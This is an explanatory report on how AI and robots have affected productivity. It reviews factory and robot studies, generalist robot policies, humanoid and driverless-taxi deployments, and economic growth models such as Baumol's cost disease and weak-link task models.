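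A smaller American survey found more positive effects. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms used AI only lightly, often by buying subscriptions, but that executives still reported gains in labour productivity. A later summary of the survey, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), reports that executives expect larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but that measured gains have been smaller than executives perceive.

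### What did AI do to factories' productivity?

The most informative evidence on factories comes from McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They helped the Census Bureau write questions about AI for a compulsory survey of manufacturers in 2021. The questions covered particular technologies, such as machine vision and self-driving carts, and six uses, including production scheduling, quality control, equipment maintenance and logistics. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of the roughly 28,500 plants that took part used any AI.

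The researchers combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. They then made three comparisons to estimate how productivity differed between plants one standard deviation apart on the index, a large gap when most plants use no AI.

| Comparison | Productivity with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% lower |
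| Plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise, 2021 | about 44% lower |

The first comparison adjusts for differences in size, industry, equipment, management, workers' education and other digital technology. It could still mislead if plants with AI differ from other plants in some way the survey did not measure. The second comparison follows about 55,000 firms over time, on the assumption that almost none used AI in 2012. Comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as a good location.

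The third comparison uses an instrumental variable, something that changes AI use but should not affect productivity in any other way. Here the variable is whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers did not name it used AI about 8% more. If the managers' answers are related to productivity only through AI use, any difference in productivity between the two groups must be due to AI.

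The 44% estimate applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise, and it seems fragile. If the 8% difference means 0.08 standard deviations, the two groups differed in productivity by less than 5%. The method turns this into a 44% loss because the groups differed so little in their use of AI. It would magnify any other cause of that difference just as much.

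The researchers checked for other causes by looking at workshops that make small custom batches and at single-plant firms, where AI expertise didn't lead to more AI use. Productivity there hardly differed between those with the expertise and those without it, as expected if expertise affects productivity only through AI use. This makes an initial productivity loss more believable, but the smaller estimates of 1–2% are a better guide to the average plant.

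Employment, sales and labour productivity then grew faster at manufacturers that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 than at other manufacturers. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because productivity first dips and later rises above its starting level.

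The evidence for the later rise is weaker than the evidence for the dip. It leaves out firms that closed, which AI may have hurt most. Firms that planned to expand may also have been more likely to try AI in the first place. The later gain among younger plants is only about as large as the average initial loss, so the study doesn't show that AI had made manufacturers more productive overall by 2021.

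### Why might productivity fall first?

Sytsma explains that a fall in measured productivity when companies adopt AI can partly reflect how their spending is counted. When a company spends money redesigning its work around AI, statisticians count much of it as a running cost, although it is an investment that will pay off later. This lowers measured productivity even if nothing has gone wrong.

McElheran and colleagues also found disruption in factories. Plants that used more AI built up larger stocks of half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut their workforces. An AI system that adjusts a machine's settings may also need to try many worse settings before it finds a better one, and the factory loses some output each time.

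Older plants lost the most productivity. Many dropped management practices that had worked well, such as having ordinary employees review performance figures. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about half of the older plants' loss. This finding fits the previous section's example of car workers who traced a badly fitting part to the chemistry of its plastic. A plant that replaces such workers, or stops asking them what they notice, may lose knowledge that its new AI system doesn't have.

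Plants that continuously made a few products lost less productivity, probably because steady production is easier to predict. Firms that used AI while expanding into new markets also lost less.

### Maintenance, quality control and scheduling

Because McElheran and colleagues combined all uses of AI into one index, their results don't show which uses raised productivity. Newer systems can do more, and Baily and colleagues list predictive maintenance and production-line design among the current uses of generative AI. But a gain in one of these tasks may not raise the output of the whole factory.

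Suppose unexpected breakdowns keep a machine idle 10% of the time. If AI predicts half of the breakdowns early enough to prevent them, the machine runs 95% of the time instead of 90% and can make 5.6% more. The factory makes 5.6% more only if this machine was the bottleneck. Otherwise, the main benefit is a lower repair bill.

Quality control has a similar limit. If 4% of a factory's products are faulty, a camera system that finds every fault protects customers but doesn't by itself produce more good products. Output rises only if the factory uses the information to prevent faults, and then by at most about 4% (100/96). Finding faults early can also save the work that later stages would have wasted on faulty products.

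Scheduling software can raise output by reducing the time machines and workers spend waiting for each other. In a warehouse, it can shorten the distance people walk to collect an order. These gains can be worth a lot to a firm with thin profits, but each is limited by the time currently wasted.

One study reports a far larger effect for factories as a whole. According to Sytsma, it found that a 1% increase in AI use by Chinese manufacturers raised their total factor productivity by 14.2%. At that rate, five such increases would nearly double productivity, which is hard to believe. Firms that were improving quickly for other reasons may have bought more AI.

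### Are factories late, or do they gain less?

The gap between software and factories has two plausible explanations. Physical industries may be late adopters that will eventually gain as much, or they may gain less even after they adopt AI. Industry averages are consistent with both. Suppose 40% of software companies use AI and gain 10% each, which raises the industry's productivity by 4%. Manufacturing's productivity might rise by only 1% because 10% of plants use AI and gain 10% each, or because 40% use it and gain 2.5% each.

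The history of electricity supports the first explanation. Electricity supplied 9% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1909 and 53% in 1929, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. Early adopters often just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after factories changed their layouts, which was possible because machines with their own motors no longer had to stand near a central engine. A similar delay with AI would not be surprising.

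In 2017, about 12% of manufacturing firms used AI in production, roughly the same share as in information services and three times the share in construction, according to MIT Sloan. Manufacturing fell behind later, as language models spread. Those models work mainly with text and code, which make up a software company's whole product but only a small part of a factory's work.

The reasons businesses give for not using AI fit the second explanation better. Among all American businesses with no plans to adopt it, the most common reason is that AI does not apply to what they do, according to the NC Department of Commerce. In the 2021 survey of factories, 43% of plant managers named cost as a barrier and 28% had difficulty finding a use for AI. Some of them may not have known what AI could do, and it can do much more now.

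Both explanations are probably partly right. Small gains can cause late adoption, because a firm that expects to gain little from AI has good reason to wait. Manufacturers have hardly begun to use AI that can control machines well, and its gains could be larger than those from language models.

Better data could show whether factories are only late to gain from AI or gain less from it than software companies do. Researchers would need to follow factories and software companies, including those that closed, for at least five years after each adopted AI. They would need to record what each firm used AI for, how many hours people worked and how much the firm produced, adjusted for quality. If factories are only late, five years after adoption they should have gained about as much as software companies had at the same stage. If factories gain less, their improvement should level off sooner, even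 in plants that reorganised their work around AI.

It would be more convincing to run an experiment in which a manufacturer with many plants introduces AI at randomly chosen ones first and compares them with the rest. But plants may share what they learn. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had 40% higher labour productivity if other plants in the same firm used it, although this figure depends on a method similar to the one behind the 44% loss. If the plants without AI also benefited, the experiment would understate AI's effect. Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing whole firms at random, but they would need many manufacturers to take part.

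## What have robots done for output, and how general are they now?

Firms that buy industrial robots usually become more productive, but the effect on whole industries looks small and may have shrunk since 2007. Those robots repeat movements that engineers program. Newer robots learn tasks from video and human demonstrations, which could let them do far more kinds of work. But in 2026 they still failed often, especially at tasks nobody had shown them.

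In official statistics, an industrial robot is a machine that can move objects or tools along at least three axes and that its users can reprogram for other jobs. Most are single arms used for welding, painting, assembly or loading other machines.

### What did robots add to productivity?

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015), the first large study, followed 14 industries in 17 mostly rich countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots were becoming much cheaper, and their average number per million hours of work rose from 0.58 to 1.48. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, that is a rise from one robot per 960 workers to one per 375.

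Graetz and Michaels ranked the industries in each country by how many robots they added per hour of work, and estimated

Δ*Y* = *γ*₁ + *γ*₂*R* + *γ*₃*X* + *ε*

Here Δ*Y* is the log growth in output per hour over the 14 years, *R* is the industry's rank from 0 to 1, and *X* is other influences, such as faster growth in the whole country. Estimates of *γ*₂ range from 0.36 to 0.57. Output per hour therefore grew 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points a year faster in the industries that added the most robots than in those that added the fewest.

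Industries might also buy robots because they are already doing well. Graetz and Michaels therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of each industry's 1980 working hours in occupations that robots could later take over, such as welding. Productivity growth in the 1990s can't have changed that share. The results were similar.

In an earlier version of *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels calculate that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which averaged 2% a year. The published version (2018) gives 0.37 points. Steam engines added about as much to annual British growth between 1850 and 1910, over a period four times as long.

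Graetz and Michaels concluded that each further robot adds less to productivity. They sorted industries into four equal groups by the number of robots added per hour of work. The top group had added more than ten times as many as the second, which had added more than ten times as many as the third. Productivity gains rose far less steeply across the groups, with output per hour growing 3.2 percentage points a year faster in the top group than in the bottom one.

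This evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than it looks because it relies on industries with hardly any robots. Suppose one industry adds 0.02 robots per million hours worked and becomes 1% more productive for an unrelated reason, while another adds 2 robots per million hours and becomes 20% more productive. The gain per robot would appear to be 50% in the first industry and 10% in the second, even though robots contributed nothing to the first industry's gain.

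Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, also object to the main result because ranking industries treats tiny differences like large ones. An industry in the middle of the ranking added 0.087 more robots per million hours than one near the bottom, and one near the top added 7.8 more than the middle one, but both gaps count as 45 places out of 100. The low ranks also include construction, education and farming, which differ from car plants in many ways besides their use of robots.

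When Bekhtiar and colleagues looked only at manufacturing, their estimate of robots' effect on productivity (*γ*₂) fell from 0.66 to 0.02, but a clear gain reappeared once they controlled for the age and sex of the workforce. For 2008–2015 they found no significant effect, with or without the industries outside manufacturing. According to Schneider's *Do robots boost productivity?* (2025), their published 2024 article puts the effect in the industries that really use robots at about half the original estimate. Robots probably did raise manufacturing productivity before 2008, but by less than Graetz and Michaels thought.

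### Firms that bought robots

Studies of individual firms find larger gains. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examined 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots, but those firms employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers.

| Extra growth at firms that bought robots, 2010–2015 | Each firm counts equally | Larger employers count more |
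|---|---|---|
| Value added (sales minus bought-in inputs) | about 20% | about 9% |
| Value added per hour worked | about 10% | about 4% |
| Total factor productivity | about 2% | none |

In Spain, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found that output rose 20–25% within four years of a firm's adopting robots.

Some of this growth came at the expense of other firms. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a firm's hours of work fall by 2.5% when the share of its competition that uses robots rises by 10 percentage points. Koch and co-authors also found large job losses at Spanish firms without robots. For example, two bakeries might each sell 100 loaves a day until one buys a robot, cuts its prices and sells 120, while the other drops to 80. The first then sells 50% more than the second, but their combined output is the same as before. They may need fewer hours to produce it, so productivity can still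 rise.

The right-hand column of the table shows that large French firms gained less than small ones. A 2026 study of Spanish firms with 10 to 200 employees found the same pattern, according to the researchers' university, the Open University of Catalonia. Large firms may already have automated the jobs that suited robots best. They also tend to start out more productive, which leaves less to improve.

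### What do all the studies show together?

Schneider, who works for VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, collected 1,849 estimates of robots' effect on productivity from 85 studies. Of these, 57% were positive and statistically significant, and only 3% were significantly negative. But Schneider concludes that robots have so far given productivity a small boost at best.

The studies measure productivity in different units, so Schneider converted each estimate into a partial correlation:

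*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *d*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *d* is roughly the number of observations minus the number of factors the study adjusts for. The result lies between −1 and 1, and economists usually call anything below 0.07 negligible. The plain average was 0.09, but the average that gave more weight to more precise estimates was 0.01.

One reason for the drop is publication bias. Schneider estimates that researchers are almost 20 times less likely to publish a significantly negative result than a significantly positive one, and almost six times less likely to publish a positive result that isn't significant. Small studies produce scattered results, so if only the high ones get published, their average is too high. Every method Schneider used to correct for this left the correlation below 0.07.

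A low correlation doesn't have to mean a low return, though. The French estimate for value added per hour has a *t* of about 5.3 and comes from about 55,000 firms, so *r* is about 0.02. That is negligible on Schneider's scale, yet the firms with robots gained about 10%. The correlation is low because only 1% of firms bought robots, so robots explain very little of the variation among French firms.

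Thirty-one of the studies give results in percentages, which are easier to interpret. After correcting for publication bias, Schneider finds that 1% more robots goes with 0.003% higher productivity, so doubling robots would raise productivity by 0.2%. Graetz and Michaels' figures imply nearly 4% per doubling.

Even a 0.2% gain in output may be a reasonable return, because robots are a small part of what firms spend on equipment. Growth accounting weights each input by its share of income, so if robots account for 0.3% of an industry's income, doubling them should add about 0.2% to output. By this measure, robots have been an ordinary investment that roughly covers its cost.

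Schneider also finds several signs of diminishing returns. Estimates from before 2008 are higher than later ones, and the number of robots kept growing. Studies that leave out the heaviest users find larger effects, while those that cover only manufacturing, where most robots work, find smaller ones. Poorer countries, which have fewer robots, seem to gain more. None of this is conclusive, because productivity growth slowed after 2008 for many other reasons and poorer countries have more room to catch up. One study Schneider cites found diminishing returns in Indonesian factories, and another found neither rising nor falling returns in European regions.

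### Five million robots

About 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | just over 600,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
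| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed 59% of the total and accounted for almost all of the growth. Factories in the rest of the world installed about 246,000 robots in each of the two years. Judging by the figures, owners retired nearly 190,000 old robots in 2025, so about three in ten new ones were replacements.

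Most new robots still go to industries that have long used them. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery accounted for 72% of China's installations, judging by the numbers in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Growth was fastest in metal and machinery, at 44%.

The federation expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year. That pace is healthy for a machinery business but far slower than the yearly doubling Binder expects once robots build robots. The forecast assumes the market will keep developing much as it has, so it could be far too low if robots became able to do many more jobs.

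### Why might returns fall, and when might they not?

Firms automate the easiest and most profitable jobs first. Suppose a car-parts plant could use robots for three jobs. Each robot costs $30,000 a year, including the engineers who program it and the fixtures that hold parts in exactly the right place. A robot would save $90,000 a year in welding, $45,000 in loading a press and $20,000 in fitting soft cables, which bend unpredictably. The plant buys the first two robots, although the second saves half as much as the first, and doesn't buy the third because it would lose money.

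The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly argues that firms will use AI to automate easy-to-learn tasks first, so returns should fall as AI moves on to harder ones. According to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), which reviews this argument, the firm studies it covers have not measured whether returns level off as firms use more AI. Schneider adds that firms may also buy what economists call so-so technologies, machines just cheap enough to replace workers but hardly better than them.

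In the example, returns fall because each job needs its own programming and fixtures. If a worker could teach the robot to fit cables in an afternoon, the yearly cost might drop to $15,000, and the third robot would pay for itself. The same robot could also weld and fit cables on the same day, so it would stand idle less. A plant that makes fifty products in small batches, for which fixed programs rarely pay, could start using robots.

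Estimates from 1993–2015 are therefore little guide to robots with wider abilities, because they measure what happened as firms ran out of good jobs for robot arms that need objects in fixed positions. More capable robots could do more jobs, but returns would presumably still fall as firms used more of them, because some jobs would still be harder than others.

### How do robots learn tasks?

Researchers call the software for such machines a generalist policy. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes it as a single model that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces the robot's movements. A conventional arm moves to positions that an engineer has entered, so it misses a cup that is five centimetres out of place unless someone has added a vision system for that job. A generalist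 policy should find the cup in the camera images and reach for it wherever it is.

The basic training method is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records what the cameras see and how the robot moves. In its simplest form, training then adjusts the policy *π* to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*a*ₜ − *π*(*o*ₜ, *ℓ*))²

At each moment *t*, *a*ₜ is the movement the person chose, *o*ₜ is the camera image and *ℓ* is the instruction. The policy learns to do what the person would have done in the same scene. If a small mistake leads to a scene that no demonstration covered, the next movement is less reliable, and errors can build up.

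Each hour of recorded demonstration takes an hour of somebody's time and a robot, so developers start from models that have already learned from other data. Vision-language-action models build on models trained on images and text, so they may recognise a stapler that no demonstration included. World action models, which *X2Real* (2026) lists as the other main approach, learn how scenes change together with the movements that change them. They can learn from ordinary video of people handling things, which is plentiful. But a video doesn't record how hard someone gripped a jar or which commands would make a robot's joints do the same, so these models need robot data too.

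### How often do they succeed?

Results depend heavily on whether the robot has practised the task. In a test by its developers, a policy called *WLA³* (2026) completed six tasks on a real robot, with objects such as an eraser, a charger and a book, 81.9% of the time on average. An older policy, π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, managed about 66%. The object positions, lighting and background differed from those in training, but both policies had trained on demonstrations of the same six tasks.

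Without such practice, success rates are far lower. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) gave several generalist policies tasks that require some physical common sense, with no extra training. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. The rate fell below 20% when something covered or partly hid the object. No policy could handle an object that had gone out of sight, because the policies cannot use what they saw earlier. Policies with quite different designs failed in similar ways, so combining them would probably not help much.

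According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation*, generalist policies usually cope better with new lighting and backgrounds than with a new camera angle or new starting positions for the robot and objects. A robot in a stranger's kitchen would face all of these changes at once, but two of the three changes in the WLA³ test were of the easier kind.

A success rate of 82% would be impressive in a laboratory but far too low for most production lines. A robot that attempts one task a minute would fail about 86 times in an eight-hour shift. To fail only once a shift, it would need a success rate of 99.8%. If a job has six steps and each succeeds 82% of the time, the robot would complete the job without a mistake only about 30% of the time (0.82⁶).

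Reliability can matter more than speed. Suppose a person packs 60 boxes an hour for eight hours, or 480 a day. A robot works at half that speed but for 20 hours, so it attempts 600 boxes. With an 82% success rate, it packs 492 boxes, slightly more than the person, but makes 108 mistakes. If each mistake takes someone two minutes to fix, that adds up to 3.6 hours of work a day. With a 99% success rate, the robot packs 594 boxes and its mistakes take only 12 minutes to fix.

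*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation* points out that public tests of robots mostly measure success in new conditions and leave out speed, repeatability and safety. The tests are also small because laboratories have few robots, and the results are hard to compare because laboratories set up their tests differently. So there is little good evidence on how fast these robots work compared with people or how many hours they run between failures, both of which a factory manager would want to know before buying one.

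### Humanoids

Humanoid robots get much of the attention because they could in principle use the same tools, stairs and workstations as people, but there are still few of them. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, roughly one for every 46 industrial robots that factories installed. Many went to laboratories, schools and shows, where they don't replace anyone's work.

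Some humanoid robots are already cheap. China's Unitree launched its small G1 in 2024 at $16,000, and 1X began taking orders for a household robot at $20,000 in October 2025. Elon Musk's target for Tesla's Optimus is $20,000 to $30,000 once Tesla makes it in large numbers. But a robot's price is a poor guide to how much work it does. 1X planned to have its own staff steer the household robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned, so some of the work would shift to them instead of being saved.

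A demonstration shows that a robot can do something at least once, and the robot's maker chooses which attempt to publish. In a pilot, a customer tries the robot on a real site, often with the maker's engineers close by. Paid work is the strongest evidence that a robot is useful, because a customer who keeps paying presumably gets something for the money.

Digit, made by Agility Robotics, was one of the first humanoid robots to do paid work. It started moving plastic boxes in a warehouse in the American state of Georgia in 2024, and Agility announced in November 2025 that it had moved more than 100,000 of them there. That averages fewer than 300 per weekday since the contract began. A person moving one box a minute would move that many in under five hours. Humanoids were doing paid work by that date, but very little of it, though later robots may do much better.

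### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best example so far of AI doing physical work on a large scale for paying customers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs them in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its taxis give more than half a million rides a week.

Their safety record is good overall. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The analysis is the company's own, but the difference is so large that moderate errors in the comparison wouldn't remove it. These are too few miles to show whether the cars also cause fewer deaths, because American drivers would have only about three fatal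 crashes over that distance, at a little over one per 100 million miles.

Rare situations are still a problem. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until the company corrects the problems.

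Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the only five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Rides on city streets continued. By the end of November, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

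The pause illustrates a drawback of software being easy to copy. When one human driver misreads a construction zone, the others can carry on. Waymo's cars all drive in much the same way, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all. But Waymo can also send a correction to its whole fleet at once.

Waymo has grown quickly for a transport company but slowly for a software company. It gave about 250,000 rides a week in April 2025 and took up to 19 months to double that. ChatGPT doubled its weekly users from 400 million to 800 million in about eight months, between February and October 2025. OpenAI needed more chips to serve them, but one chip can serve many people. A taxi carries one party at a time and drives back empty from some trips.

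At 25 rides a day per car, half a million rides a week require about 2,900 cars, and ten times as many rides would require another 26,000. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so they could supply that many, although the sensors and computers might take longer. Waymo's caution probably limits its growth more than supply does. In each new city, it tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads. Its freeway service shows what can happen when the cars meet something they have not learned to handle.

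## Would smarter software yield less and less if physical work stayed slow?

Yes, as long as software can't take over the physical work. Economists have built several models in which better software raises output only up to a ceiling, and their arithmetic is sound. The height of the ceiling depends on how well thinking can substitute for physical work, which nobody has measured directly. The ceiling also rises whenever physical output does, so it would matter much less if robots could do most physical jobs.

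### Baumol's slow sector

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how growth can slow when productivity rises quickly in one part of an economy and hardly at all in another. Suppose a town has 60 workers, each of whom can write one report or give one haircut an hour, and customers always want equal numbers of both. With 30 people in each job, the town gets 30 reports and 30 haircuts an hour. If software doubles the writers' speed, 20 writers and 40 hairdressers can supply 40 of each, a gain of a third. A second doubling raises output by 20%, to 48 of each, and a third raises it by 11%. The gains shrink because a growing share of the workers cut hair, which takes as long as it did before. Even if software wrote every report and all 60 workers cut hair, the town would get only 60 haircuts an hour.

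Haircuts also become more expensive relative to reports, which is why economists call this Baumol's cost disease. After three doublings, a haircut costs as much as eight reports.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, applied this reasoning to computers. The cost disease reverses if customers readily replace haircuts with reports, because their spending then moves towards the good that improves fastest and growth speeds up. To see which pattern holds, Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 kinds of American consumption since 1929. The goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, as Baumol expected, but this shift slowed the growth of consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Phones, internet services and similar products were exceptions and took a growing share.

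### Can information replace other inputs?

Nordhaus focused more on production than on consumer spending, because only substitution in production could make growth accelerate without limit. His model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software), and the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them. If σ is below 1, information capital earns a shrinking share of income as it gets cheaper, and growth in output per person fades to zero. If σ is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production.

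Growth then accelerates because computers help to make more computers. Once they do nearly all the work, output is roughly *A* · *K*, where *K* is the stock of computers and *A* is what each one produces in a year. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, *K* grows by 2% a year when *A* is 0.1 and by 20% a year when *A* has risen to 1. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and computers improving by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years.

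Nordhaus proposed six signs that would show whether a real economy was on this path. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of them and adds new ones, such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| Sign of approaching rapid growth | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between labour and capital above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to track |
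| Productivity growth speeding up | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, but about 100 years from the threshold | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No | Dropped because the ratio could eventually fall |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Yes, but more than 100 years from the threshold | Mild to strong evidence |
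| Fast productivity growth that official figures miss | No | Dropped for lack of regular data |

The threshold is economic growth of 20% a year. Nordhaus estimated how long the two positive trends would take to reach the levels associated with that growth, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows 12 indicators. It rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees no decisive evidence overall. An indicator can get a strong rating without any change in its trend, because the lab compares it with the range it would probably have stayed in if its trend had stopped in 2010. Capital's share of income, for example, gets a strong rating because it has kept rising as it did before.

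These tests are better at confirming a transformation than predicting one. In Nordhaus's simulation, σ is above 1 from the start, yet decades pass before growth becomes extraordinary. An economist who looked only at growth in the early years would wrongly conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

### How intelligence saturates

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy differently, into physical output *P* and intelligence output *I*. Physical output includes everything that someone has to do in person, so a surgeon and a classroom teacher count as physical workers even though their jobs require a lot of thought. Total output is

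*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

If *P* and *I* both start at 1, *τ* is the share of income that goes to the physical side. Suppose *τ* is 0.5 and physical output stays at 1. When σ is 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and a tenfold rise in intelligence gives

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1.82

The second fraction is already so small that more intelligence can hardly raise *Y*. If that fraction fell to zero, *Y* would be 1/0.5, or 2. When σ is 2, *ρ* is 0.5, and the same tenfold rise gives (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.33. The term containing *I* then keeps growing as *I* rises, so *Y* has no ceiling.

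| Intelligence output | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.94 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 7.47 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.79 | 16.6 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.83 | 512 | No ceiling |

Whenever σ is below 1, the ceiling is *P* · (1/*τ*)^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows that this ceiling can still allow large gains. At σ = 0.9, thinking and physical work are complements, yet the ceiling is 512 times today's output, which is too high to matter for a long time.

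Even a low limit on how far AI can raise output leaves room for a lot of growth. If AI doubled an economy's output over 20 years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is more than the usual total annual growth in American income per person.

### Is σ known?

Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6 and acknowledge that no one has measured it directly. They take the number from research by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval on how easily American manufacturers substitute capital for labour, which gave values between 0.5 and 0.7. They reason that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like an intelligence input.

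That is a poor match for a factory, where many workers lift, weld and pack, and the capital includes computers and control software. The borrowed figure therefore mostly describes how easily machines can replace a mixture of physical and mental work. The elasticity between thinking and physical work could be lower, since an excavator moves nothing without someone to control it. It could also be higher, because people can sometimes choose a different product. For example, a company can replace travel with software by holding a meeting over video instead of flying its staff to another city. Kording and Marinescu note that σ would rise over time if technology turned more physical tasks into virtual ones.

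The value of *τ* is uncertain too. Kording and Marinescu say such shares are hard to estimate, and they use illustrative values. One of their measures of physical work is the share of American workers who need to use their feet or legs, about 30%. If *τ* were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at σ = 0.6 would rise from 2.8 to 6.1.

They also cite evidence that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, though some of it is only loosely related. Among the top 3% of earners, people who earn more score slightly lower on cognitive tests. The psychologist Lewis Terman excluded two future Nobel prizewinners from his study of gifted children because their IQs were too low. These comparisons cover only the narrow range of human ability, and success also depends on luck, family and ambition, so we can infer little from them about software that could run as thousands of copies.

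The history of computing is more relevant. The price of computing power has roughly halved every two years, yet information technology added no more than 1 percentage point to annual economic growth, even when its contribution peaked in the 1990s and 2000s. That is consistent with something else limiting output.

Income figures are also consistent with a σ below 1. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend a growing share of their money on computers as they got cheaper. But *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The recent AI boom may be changing this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that information equipment's share of business equipment has returned to its level in the early 2000s. Past computers also did only certain jobs,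 so the pattern may not hold for machines that can do others.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti use a more detailed model in which production consists of many tasks that either people or machines can do. A firm switches a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but σ across tasks is well below 1, so every task is essential. Economists call a slow essential task a weak link. The idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the simple rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

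This model has the same kind of ceiling. If machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is those tasks' share of income today. Jones gives the example of software, which is about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. That result assumes σ is 0.5. With the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%.

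The 2% share is a narrow measure, based on the publishing industries that include software companies. Bontadini and colleagues' wider definition, used in the earlier section on software, covers 6.3% of American business. On that definition, unlimited software would add nearly 7% at σ = 0.5. More importantly, the example covers only what software does now. It leaves out changes such as software that could drive lorries, which would take over a task people do now.

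Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives a gain of about 19%. Jones's later essay, as Conversable Economist summarised it, also gives a gain of 19%, but from automating half of all inputs. The formula matches that result if σ is 0.2, but gives 35% if σ is 0.3. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.2 therefore nearly halves the estimated gain.

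### What did automation contribute in the past?

To forecast AI's effect, Jones and Tonetti first estimate what earlier automation did. They break it down as follows:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline is how fast TFP would have grown if machines had improved at their tasks no faster than people did at theirs. TFP in American business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital earned 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying 3.6 by 0.35 gives about 1.3 points, which is more than the 1.2% total, so the baseline was slightly negative and machines' faster improvement accounts for all the growth.

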